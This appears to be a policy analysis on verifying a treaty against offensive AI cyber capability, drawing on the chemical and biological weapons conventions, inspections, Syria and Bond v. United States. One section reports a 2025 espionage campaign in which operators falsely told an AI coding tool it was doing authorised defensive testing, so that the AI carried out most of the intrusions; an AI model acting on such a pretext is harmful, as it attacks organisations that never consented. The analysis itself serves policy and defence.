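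Limiting intelligence services to reading and copying would make that damage unlawful, but they would still be able to do it. A stricter version could also forbid them to enter systems that are useful to an intruder mainly for sabotage, such as the controls of a water plant. The services would object that they need to study an enemy's infrastructure, as a saboteur also would.

The case for military use resembles what governments said about tear gas in 1932. Switching off a radar by computer may kill nobody, whereas bombing it may kill the crew. But an army has to prepare in peacetime, and the draft's restriction to armed conflict limits only when it may attack. The army could still build the system years before. Banning code that spreads by itself would reduce the harm to civilians, though it too would leave most military systems lawful.

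The chemical convention avoided this by permitting no military purpose that depends on poisoning. The same rule for AI would let armies use these systems to write software or test their own networks, but not keep any for breaking into an enemy's networks. Major powers have shown no willingness to accept that. If the rule made exceptions for both intelligence and military operations, a government agency could justify keeping almost any capable AI system, and the ban on possession would barely restrict states.

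Some obligations would remain. A state could not lawfully keep an AI system for stealing money from foreign banks or attacking hospitals, although outsiders could rarely prove that purpose from the system alone. It would have to prosecute private individuals who held such a system without a permitted purpose, and it could not supply them with one. These duties are worth having, but they would make the treaty an agreement to stop the capability from spreading, with some rules on how states use their own systems. States without hacking units might well object, as the smaller states did in 1925, that the treaty favours states that already have the capability.

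If the major powers will accept nothing stronger, the exceptions for intelligence and military operations should at least be in a separate article that expires after a fixed period. States that wanted to keep the exceptions would then have to win a vote to renew them. Under the chemical convention, the burden fell on the states that wanted to narrow the police exception, and they needed 19 years to restrict one kind of gas.

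## Inferring purpose from evidence

A list of permitted purposes is of little use unless someone can tell which purpose a holder really has. Holders may lie, and an honest holder's plans can change, so a drafter has to decide what should count as evidence of purpose.

### The question put to the 1932 committee

In November 1932 the steering body of the disarmament conference sent its expert committee a questionnaire about a treaty that would let states make, import and store any chemical, and would ban only the intention to use those chemicals for war. The steering body asked from what facts that intention could be deduced. It suggested the way a government intervened in its chemical industry, abnormally large output, abnormal stocks, or "other facts".

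In its report to the League of Nations, the committee saw no way to prove that war was the real aim when a government supported chemical factories. The government might support them because its farmers needed fertiliser, its textile mills needed dyes, or its doctors needed arsenic compounds against tropical diseases. The same factories would also prepare the country for war, since a plant that makes nitrogen fertiliser can help to make explosives.

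The committee found large stocks almost as hard to interpret. Firms hold extra stock in case demand changes, as it does for dyes with fashion and for fertiliser with the weather. They also build up stock before launching a product, and some keep a chemical that nobody buys any more, hoping to find a new use for it. Even manufacturers, who lose money on unsold goods, often misjudged how much to make. Any legal limit on stocks would have to be so high that it would probably stop nobody. The committee concluded that an abnormal stock could at most be a sign of preparation for war, and only if other facts pointed the same way.

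It made one exception, for a government that ordered chemicals for itself that seemed useful only for gas warfare. Others could call on that government "to prove the legitimacy of its action". The two conventions later extended roughly this approach to all poisons and germs, but neither settles which side has to prove the purpose.

The committee was right that these signs rarely prove anything. But asking a government for an explanation requires much less than proof, and a bad explanation is itself evidence.

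### How quantity becomes evidence

The chemical convention's test of types and quantities makes intention partly measurable. The holder names a purpose, and an official estimates how much of the chemical that purpose requires and compares the estimate with the amount held.

Take phosgene, which killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas. Industry now uses millions of tonnes of it a year, mostly to make plastics. Suppose officials find it in three places (the figures are invented):

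| Holder | Claimed purpose | Amount held | Amount needed per year | How long the stock would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Testing gas-mask filters | 50 grams | 100 grams | Six months |
| Factory | Making plastics | 10 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | Under an hour |
| Army depot | Testing gas-mask filters | 500 tonnes | 100 grams | 5 million years |

The factory handles far more phosgene in a year than the depot holds, but it passes easily because it uses the gas almost as fast as it makes it. Real factories try to work this way because phosgene is dangerous to store. The depot fails even if nobody finds a secret order to attack. The comparison works well here because, as the 1932 committee noted, testing protective equipment takes tiny amounts compared with an attack.

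But the result depends heavily on the claimed purpose. If the depot's commander says the gas is a reserve for the plastics factory, 500 tonnes looks modest, because the factory would use it up in less than two days. Officials would then have to check the claim. They could ask for the contract and delivery records, and ask why an army is storing a factory's raw material. The containers might also help, because a factory has no use for phosgene in thousands of cylinders small enough for a soldier to carry.

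A state can also pass the test by keeping no stockpile. Pearson (2006), in *The Importance of Implementation of the General Purpose Criterion*, points out that Iraq under Saddam Hussein wanted chemical weapons to use at a time of its choosing, not for retaliation. It therefore didn't need agents that would keep for years. A government with that aim could make its agents shortly before an attack, and inspectors who came earlier would find no abnormal stock. An AI model that writes exploits on demand presents the same difficulty, because its holder doesn't need to stockpile them.

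### National Authorities

Governments, rather than the OPCW, make most judgements about purpose. Each member of the chemical convention must set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and coordinates implementation at home. Each state decides what form this office takes. The OPCW's *National Implementation Framework* advises these offices to involve customs officers, police, laboratories, transport firms and retailers, since any of them may notice a suspicious order.

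This work started slowly. Pearson quotes Julian Perry Robinson, a chemical weapons specialist, who observed in 2000 that the OPCW's staff looked only at the 29 chemicals and 14 chemical families in the schedules. Robinson concluded that National Authorities were "primarily responsible" for applying the criterion to everything else. Britain's authority mentioned the criterion in its report for 1999 but didn't give it a full section until its report for 2003, six years after the convention took effect.

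The number of chemicals partly explains the delay. A task force that reported in 2003 wanted a risk assessment of about 5,000 chemicals, and a European inventory listed more than 100,000 substances. Pearson proposed using the information that companies already give regulators under safety and environmental laws. A regulator who knows how much of a poison a factory normally uses is well placed to notice an unusual order.

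A national authority for AI could start similarly, from the records that companies already keep to bill customers and detect abuse. It would learn little about people who run open-weight models on their own computers, much as a chemical regulator learns little about poisons made at home.

### Proving purpose in court

In a criminal trial, prosecutors usually have to prove what the defendant knew or intended. In the 1980s, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large amounts of thiodiglycol, which textile and ink makers use but which the 1932 committee had already named as an easily obtained ingredient of mustard gas. Because the chemical had both uses, the case depended on whether he knew what Iraq wanted it for. Van Anraat claimed he thought it was for textiles. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes, for what the *Commentary to the Draft Convention* describes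 as "knowingly supplying chemicals" for Iraq's weapons.

*A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues, 1998), to which the *Commentary* belongs, would write the general purpose criterion into criminal law by taking its definitions of the weapons from the two treaties. It adds two protections for the accused, who would commit a crime only by acting "knowingly" and could plead a reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful. Acting on a superior's orders would not be a defence.

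These protections would suit a cyber treaty too. A security tester whose client lied about owning a network has attacked someone else's computers, but may have had good reason to think the work was authorised.

National penalties also vary in severity. New Zealand, for example, set a maximum sentence of ten years for breaking its ban on biological weapons, but life imprisonment for similar offences involving chemical weapons. The *Commentary* presents such differences as a reason to establish a common international crime.

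### *Bond v. United States*

The best-known case on the general purpose criterion is the US Supreme Court's *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. According to the Court's opinion, Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and bought potassium dichromate, a photography chemical, on Amazon. Over about seven months, she went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob.

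Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but Bond hoped to cause a rash. The powders were easy to see, and the friend touched them only once, burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water. She complained to the local police, who took no action. Postal inspectors then put up cameras, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises the US Congress, notes that she pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal. She was sentenced to six years in prison.

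The weapons charge against Bond rested on the 1998 act that put the chemical convention into American law. The act copies the criterion almost word for word, including the condition, quoted by the US Supreme Court, that "the type and quantity is consistent with such a purpose". Revenge is not a peaceful purpose, so Bond's conduct seemed to fall within the act's literal terms, as Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* observes. The small amount didn't help her, because quantity matters only when there is a permitted purpose to compare it with.

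All nine justices nevertheless voted to overturn the conviction. Six did so by reading the act narrowly. The US Constitution leaves most ordinary crime to the states, and these justices wanted a clear sign that Congress had meant to change that. They did not find one in the act's definition, which was broad enough to cover the detergent under a kitchen sink. They wrote that, on the government's reading, a parent who considered poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon.

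The majority added that nobody would ordinarily call Bond's powders a chemical weapon, and that Pennsylvania could have prosecuted her for assault. As Arms Control Law's *Chemical Weapons before the US Supreme Court* (2014) explains, the Court attributed the ambiguity to the definition's "improbably broad reach", the serious consequences of that breadth, and the treaty's focus on war and terrorism. It declined to rule on what the convention itself covers, but doubted that a treaty about chemical weapons "has anything to do with Bond's conduct".

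Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the definition was perfectly clear and that Bond had broken the law. He would have struck down the act as applied to her because he thought Congress had no power to punish such a local crime. He also objected that the majority had made a broad law "broad and unintelligible", since people would now have to guess which poisonings counted, such as whether detergent would become a weapon if someone put it in a neighbourhood drinking fountain.

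Scalia had the better reading of the text, but the majority's discomfort is a useful warning. A purpose clause with no lower limit makes even a minor poisoning a violation of an arms control treaty, and judges may respond by narrowing the law in ways its drafters can't predict.

A similar clause for AI would catch ordinary crimes even more often, because far more people have a coding assistant than have an arsenic compound at work. If a jealous husband used an assistant to get into his wife's email, and it was capable enough for the treaty to cover it, he would be holding a prohibited weapon.

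One solution would be to set a minimum level of harm, but people could stay just below it. The *Commentary* makes the same objection to minimum quantities of poison. It would be better to let states handle minor cases under the computer crime laws that most already have. The treaty could provide that a state meets its duty if such a law punishes the act. This would not make any act lawful, and prosecutors would not have to treat the husband's laptop as a weapon.

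### What could replace quantity for AI

Counting the copies of a model reveals very little about its purpose, but an official can compare the holder's actions with what the claimed purpose requires.

Suppose a security firm has a contract to test 200 computers at one bank. If its AI agent enters only those computers, its activity fits that purpose. If the agent enters 240, someone may have described the limits badly, or the agent may have strayed without anyone intending it. If it enters 5,000 computers at 30 organisations, the contract covers at most 4% of them, and the firm has to account for the rest.

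When someone claims to have been testing a system, the owner's permission is probably the best evidence. A genuine tester should have a document, dated before the test, that names the systems and the person who agreed. An official can call that person, which is much easier than finding out what the tester was thinking. Permission is less helpful for judging researchers who attack their own copies of software, because they can give it to themselves, or intelligence services, because they don't ask for it.

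The choice of targets can reveal a purpose even when there are few of them. A spy may want only one computer, so a low number proves little. But a firm that claims to test banks would find it hard to explain an intrusion into a journalist's phone or the controls of a water plant. Some researchers contact millions of computers on the internet to measure how common a known flaw is, so officials should count only the systems that someone enters.

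Concealment is weaker evidence of malicious purpose than it sounds. Companies often hire testers to see whether their own security staff would notice an intruder, so the testers have to hide from the staff. They don't hide from the person who hired them, though, and they have no good reason to give an AI company a false name.

Persistence after discovery is harder to explain as legitimate testing, because a tester stops when the client says so. A determined intruder tries to get back in after the owner has removed them, or opens new accounts after an AI company has closed the old ones. However, this evidence appears only after someone has caught the intruder, by which time the data may be gone.

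Usage logs are the closest equivalent to a factory's stock ledger. They record what people asked a model to do, what it did and when, and an investigator can compare them with a contract. An AI company can keep these logs only for models on its own servers, and a dishonest holder who runs a model elsewhere can delete the logs. Logs can also contain details of flaws that a client has not yet fixed, so honest firms have good reason not to give them to a foreign inspector.

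### The espionage campaign of 2025

One real campaign relied on a false claim of authorised testing. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company said it was highly confident that the Chinese state backed the group responsible.

The group tried to get into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few cases. Its targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign.

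The operators had told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. A model can't easily disprove this from a conversation, because a real tester might write the same thing. The claim was easy to test outside the conversation. A busy security firm may well have 30 clients, but it would have a signed agreement with each one. If the operators had forged these agreements, each supposed client could have denied signing.

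Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. It could do this because it had access to its users' activity, but that access did not prevent the successful intrusions. Some outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail to check its claims. A treaty body would face the same problem if its main evidence came from a private company's records.

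The evidence disproved the operators' claimed purpose but did not establish that their real purpose was forbidden. A treaty with an exception for intelligence gathering would have allowed the campaign if a state agency had run it openly and only to copy files. If a rule required holders to declare their purpose truthfully, investigators could prove a violation by showing that the operators' claim was false, without establishing their real purpose.

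### Access for verified defenders

AI companies have begun to verify customers' identities before letting them use models for sensitive security work. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and in April added higher levels of verification that unlock more abilities. Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

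OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels worked by May. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused a request for a working exploit for a published flaw. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live computer. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, would do both.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary model. The access levels therefore differed more in the customers' presumed purpose than in the model's capability. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence about who was using the model, which systems they were targeting and whether they had permission.

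On 5 November 2026 OpenAI introduced a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set. This should help against an agent that enters the wrong network by mistake, but not against a user who sets dishonest limits.

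The rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated on 6 October 2026, are unusually detailed. They set out three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access adds authorised intrusion tests and writing exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each.
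- Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

To get Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and must show evidence of its skills and of the company's security programme. An outside testing firm can qualify through professional accreditation or, if it is small, with documents such as a recent test report or client reference. Approval initially covers only work on the customer's own systems and some independent research, so a firm needs separate permission to serve clients.

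No level permits extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage or attacks that disable a service. Anthropic normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

These rules resemble the chemical convention's test. The three levels limit the type of work, and the caps on users limit its quantity, though only very roughly, because one person can direct many AI agents. The permission checks also depend partly on trust, since a company's own team needs only the company's confirmation, not a signed letter from the owner of every target. That is reasonable when a bank tests its own network, but it would be too weak for a treaty.

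Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still block some legitimate work by approved users, but neither its programme rules nor OpenAI's May announcement includes an error rate. A drafter would need to know how often the checks stop honest users and how often they let attackers through.

Honest applicants probably far outnumber attackers, so it matters both how many attackers a check catches and how many honest people it wrongly rejects. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A check that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly rejects 2% of honest people would reject 95 attackers and 1,998 honest applicants. Rejection would be poor evidence of a hostile purpose, because more than 95% of the people rejected would be honest. The other five attackers would get verified accounts, so approval wouldn't guarantee a peaceful purpose.

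Governments would also object to relying on these programmes because Anthropic and the US government decide together who may use the most sensitive level. Few rivals of the United States would accept their judgement about which foreign testers are legitimate.

When a government runs a model on its own computers, no outside company checks its identity or keeps its records. A treaty would have to require the government to keep those records itself, along with written permission from the owner of every outside system it claimed to be testing.

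## How the two conventions check compliance

Records and permission letters prove little if no outsider may read them, and the two conventions differ on whether outsiders may inspect. The chemical convention gives OPCW inspectors the right to enter factories and military bases in 193 states. The biological convention applies much the same criterion to germs and toxins but has no inspectors. This is the closest comparison a drafter will find between a purpose-based ban with inspection and one without, although germs and chemicals also differ in other ways.

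### Declarations and thresholds

Checking under the chemical convention starts with paperwork. A new member declares any chemical weapons and weapons plants it has. After that it reports every year on civilian sites that handle certain chemicals above a set amount. A second, usually higher amount opens the site to routine inspection. Both amounts depend on the schedule the chemical is in:

| Chemical | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
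|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Over 100 grams made for research or medicine; any amount made for protective work | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2, poisons | Over 100 kg (1 kg for the drug BZ) | Over 1 tonne (10 kg for BZ) |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes |

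The last row is there because a plant that makes pesticides may have equipment that could also make nerve agents. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower threshold because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur.

These thresholds save small firms a lot of paperwork, but a cheat can also avoid reporting by staying below them. Someone who bought 500 kilograms of a Schedule 2 precursor to make a nerve agent would be breaking the ban, but that amount would not by itself trigger a reporting requirement.

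### Routine inspections

Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and can stay for four days. Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants get five days' notice and a one-day visit. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals, which should not be there.

OPCW inspectors seldom take samples at industrial sites. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) lists 200 industrial inspections planned for 2025 and only six missions to collect and analyse samples. The organisation cut its inspections during the pandemic and is working back up to 241 a year by 2027. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to routine inspection, so 200 visits a year would reach the average site once in 25 years, though inspectors visit the riskiest sites much more often.

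Most verification under the chemical convention follows its schedules, so the ban covers much more than inspectors check. Chlorine is not in the table because it is an element, not an organic chemical. Police stocks of tear gas are also exempt from regular inspection, so the OPCW cannot verify that only the police use it.

In February 2026 five European governments announced that Alexei Navalny, who survived a nerve agent attack in 2020 but died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, and chemists have also made it in laboratories since the 1990s while looking for new painkillers. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX but is on no schedule. In the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the OPCW's head replied that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whether it came from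 a frog or a laboratory. Routine inspections would not have looked for epibatidine, just as they would not have looked for the Novichok agent used in Salisbury.

The convention therefore relies on each state to police unscheduled chemicals on its own territory. By late 2025, 131 members had passed comprehensive laws to do this, and the other 62 had partial laws or none.

### Challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use

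Negotiators added challenge inspections to cover sites that a state has not declared. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another member state at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. This takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

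The accused state keeps some control over what the inspectors see. It has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to let them into the site, although they may check vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. It can cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit chemical analysis to a search for scheduled chemicals. The negotiators made these concessions to protect military and commercial secrets.

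No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It can also expect the other state to request one in return. The power to request an inspection may still deter some cheats, but after almost 30 years without use, probably no one fears it much.

If a state believes someone has used chemical weapons, it can request an investigation of alleged use. The OPCW must then send a team quickly to interview witnesses, examine victims and collect samples. The OPCW cannot open an investigation itself. When several African governments raised allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war in 2025, it could only follow the news and wait for a properly supported request.

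### The declared stockpiles

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best for weapons that states declared. According to the OPCW, while a state destroyed its stockpile, inspectors stayed at the plant continuously, watched the process on cameras and checked the records. The United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapon on 7 July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky. The OPCW (2023) puts the total destroyed worldwide at 72,304.34 tonnes. Russia had the largest share, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in 2017.

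The destruction was completed 16 years after the original 2007 deadline, but the delay only slightly diminishes the result. No other treaty has eliminated so large a declared arsenal under international inspection. The general purpose criterion had little to do with the destruction, because the states that declared the weapons agreed that they were weapons, so nobody had to judge their purpose.

### What Syria declared and what it hid

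Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It listed 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). Ships took the chemicals abroad for destruction in 2014, during the civil war.

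Inspectors soon found that Syria's declaration did not match the evidence. Samples from places where Syria had declared no nerve agents contained traces of them, and Syria's explanations kept changing. The inspectors eventually listed 26 problems, of which 19 were still unresolved in March 2026. But they could visit only the places the government allowed, and they could not find the missing weapons.

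After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let the inspectors in and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the same type as those fired at Ghouta (UN News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Syria then reported another production plant and a nerve-agent ingredient it had not declared before. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014 (The Algemeiner, *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

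More than 100 locations may have played a part in Syria's old chemical weapons programme, and even a willing government can lose track of the evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors had to wait for safe conditions, and when they arrived in January 2026 the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had ended up at a local scrapyard. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect the country's declaration ever to be completely accurate.

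Inspectors were therefore right to warn about hidden chemical weapons, but the weapons were found only after Syria's government changed. The early inspections probably still saved lives, because after 2014 Assad's forces relied mostly on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin. They still had some sarin, though, and used it to kill dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017.

### How investigators established chlorine use

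Syria did not have to declare its industrial chlorine, and the purpose of a cylinder became clear only when a helicopter dropped it on a town. Investigators then had to prove the attack had happened, which was difficult because chlorine disperses quickly and its usual residue, chloride, is also in table salt.

The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria in 2014, and a separate team to examine Syria's declaration. Ahmet Üzümcü, who headed the organisation at the time, wrote in a foreword to Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021) that the convention had not specifically foreseen either team. For years the teams often had to work from neighbouring countries, interviewing survivors and doctors and testing samples that others had collected.

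Investigators reached Douma, a town near Damascus, about two weeks after an attack in April 2018 killed more than 40 people. They found a yellow gas cylinder on a roof above a hole in the concrete, and another on a bed under a damaged ceiling. Laboratories found no nerve agent, but samples from the buildings contained chlorinated compounds not normally found there, which suggested that a reactive form of chlorine had been present. Engineers calculated whether cylinders falling from the air could have caused the damage. In 2019 the investigators concluded that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

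The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. An earlier joint UN-OPCW team did, but Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to create a new team to identify those responsible. In 2023 that team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the Douma cylinders. Russia and Assad's government maintained that rebels had staged the scene, and two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the mission's findings. The new team examined the staging theory in detail and rejected it.

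Such investigations are slow. The team's report on a cylinder dropped on Kafr Zeita in October 2016 did not appear until January 2026. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

Punishment was even slower and milder. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and correct its declaration. Syria did neither, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR), and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights, including its vote. Trapp thinks the convention's system for handling violations worked well until the attacks in Syria divided the member states. That is a fair judgement of routine business, but the system also has to work when the violator has a powerful ally.

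### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed a biological weapons treaty that would have let the UN investigate alleged use. The United States and the Soviet Union dropped that provision from the final text. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. The United States had already given up biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and did not consider inspection essential.

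Biology also makes inspection harder. A government that plans to attack with a nerve agent needs tonnes of it, but a government can grow a large amount of anthrax from a tiny sample when it decides to attack. Vaccine factories use the same fermenters that could grow the anthrax. Anthrax also occurs in soil, so finding it near a laboratory may not be evidence of a weapons programme.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state that suspects a violation can ask for a meeting of the members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto and Russia has one now. Russia made the first formal complaint to the Council in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a germ weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation.

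### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the biological convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975. In between, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that secretly worked on germ weapons for the military. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and is the largest known. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, could have made hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war. Much of the programme was reserve capacity like this, so an inspector might have found the factory but no stockpile.

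In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Some American scientists, including Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues then visited the city and mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the plant.

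Outsiders had learned the scale of the programme in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites under a private arrangement with Moscow. Although their hosts obstructed them, the experts saw equipment that a vaccine institute does not need, such as a chamber for testing explosions, and left convinced that the programme was offensive. So even an obstructed inspection revealed a good deal. A later agreement on mutual visits broke down in the 1990s, before foreigners had seen the main military laboratories. The US government still says Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

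Iraq is a better example of how inspectors can apply the quantity test to germs. UN inspectors went there after the 1991 Gulf War with powers that no ordinary treaty provides. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so this was nearly two centuries' supply. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing germ agents in bulk, and the next month, after a senior official defected, it admitted filling weapons with them. It had signed the biological convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991.

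### The draft protocol of 2001

After the Soviet and Iraqi revelations, members of the biological convention negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001 to add inspections. The final draft, about 200 pages long, would have created an organisation similar to the OPCW. States would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and many of their vaccine plants. Inspectors would have made short visits to randomly selected declared sites, and states could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

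On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and said that no changes would help. Its negotiators argued that the proposed site visits would not catch a careful cheat but would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. The talks required consensus, so the rejection ended them. Other governments also had objections, and several had spent years trying to use the protocol to weaken export controls.

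The Americans were probably right that a cheat could clean up a declared site before an announced visit. But the chemical convention's routine inspections have the same weakness, and the alternative to the draft protocol was no visits. It would at least have forced a programme like Biopreparat to keep up a false story in front of foreign scientists year after year. Its supporters have a harder time showing that this would have justified the burden on thousands of honest laboratories.

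### The working group since 2022

Verification stayed off the formal agenda for two decades. In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the group's ninth session, in August 2026, delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but remained far apart on export controls, with only five days of negotiation left.

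The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with delegates hoping to agree on recommendations for a 2027 conference of all members. A path towards stronger verification was still under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. That is a long way from a text that would provide for inspections. In a video message to the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

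### Whether an unverified ban is worth having

Critics say that a ban without inspectors disarms only the countries that keep their promises. Their best evidence is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew enormously after the Soviet Union had promised not to have one. A ban may also help a country that cheats, because other countries feel safer and spend less on defence.

The history fits this argument less well than it first appears. The United States ended its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty did not disarm it. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons for decades and might well have continued without a treaty. The argument would be stronger for a weapon that honest states find useful, as many find hacking, because by complying they would give up something their rivals kept.

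Supporters of the biological convention reply that it sets a norm. No government today claims a right to possess germ weapons, and those that have built them since 1975 have lied about it. Secrecy is expensive, and a single defector, such as Pasechnik, can expose a secret programme. The convention also gives states a reason to pass criminal laws, which they can enforce against private individuals without international inspectors. Even so, the Soviet Union kept up its germ weapons programme for almost 20 years, which suggests that a norm changes what governments will admit to more reliably than what they do.

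The treaties' effect is hard to measure because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The number of states known to have chemical or biological weapons has fallen, but the end of the Cold War and the spread of nuclear weapons may explain part of that. States also tend to join treaties that ban weapons they don't want. Comparing the two conventions doesn't isolate their effect either, because biological weapons are harder to control in battle than nerve agents, so fewer generals wanted them to begin with.

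Under the chemical convention, inspectors watched the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and found that Syria's declaration was false. The biological convention gave nobody the right to enter the Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk.

Inspections also make finding no violation stronger evidence of compliance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a government has a secret weapons programme, and that inspections would expose it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%. If only spies and defectors could expose the programme, and they would succeed one time in ten, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. A decade with no violation found is therefore weaker evidence of compliance under the biological convention than under the chemical one.

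## What inspectors could check in code and AI models

OPCW inspectors compare chemical stocks on site with a state's declaration, take samples and watch the state destroy its weapons. A treaty on offensive AI cyber capability would need an equivalent of each step for attack code and for the AI models that write it.

### Chemical inspection steps applied to code

A state could declare that it holds 40 exploits, but the number would mean little unless the state also named the software they attack, which would help others find the flaws. Inspectors can check a chemical plant's declaration against its purchases, deliveries and waste, but writing an exploit leaves no similar evidence except records on the author's own computer.

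Sampling works even less well, because an inspector who copies an exploit has the whole exploit, whereas a chemist who takes a few drops of sarin for analysis leaves behind the rest of the stock, which is as dangerous as before.

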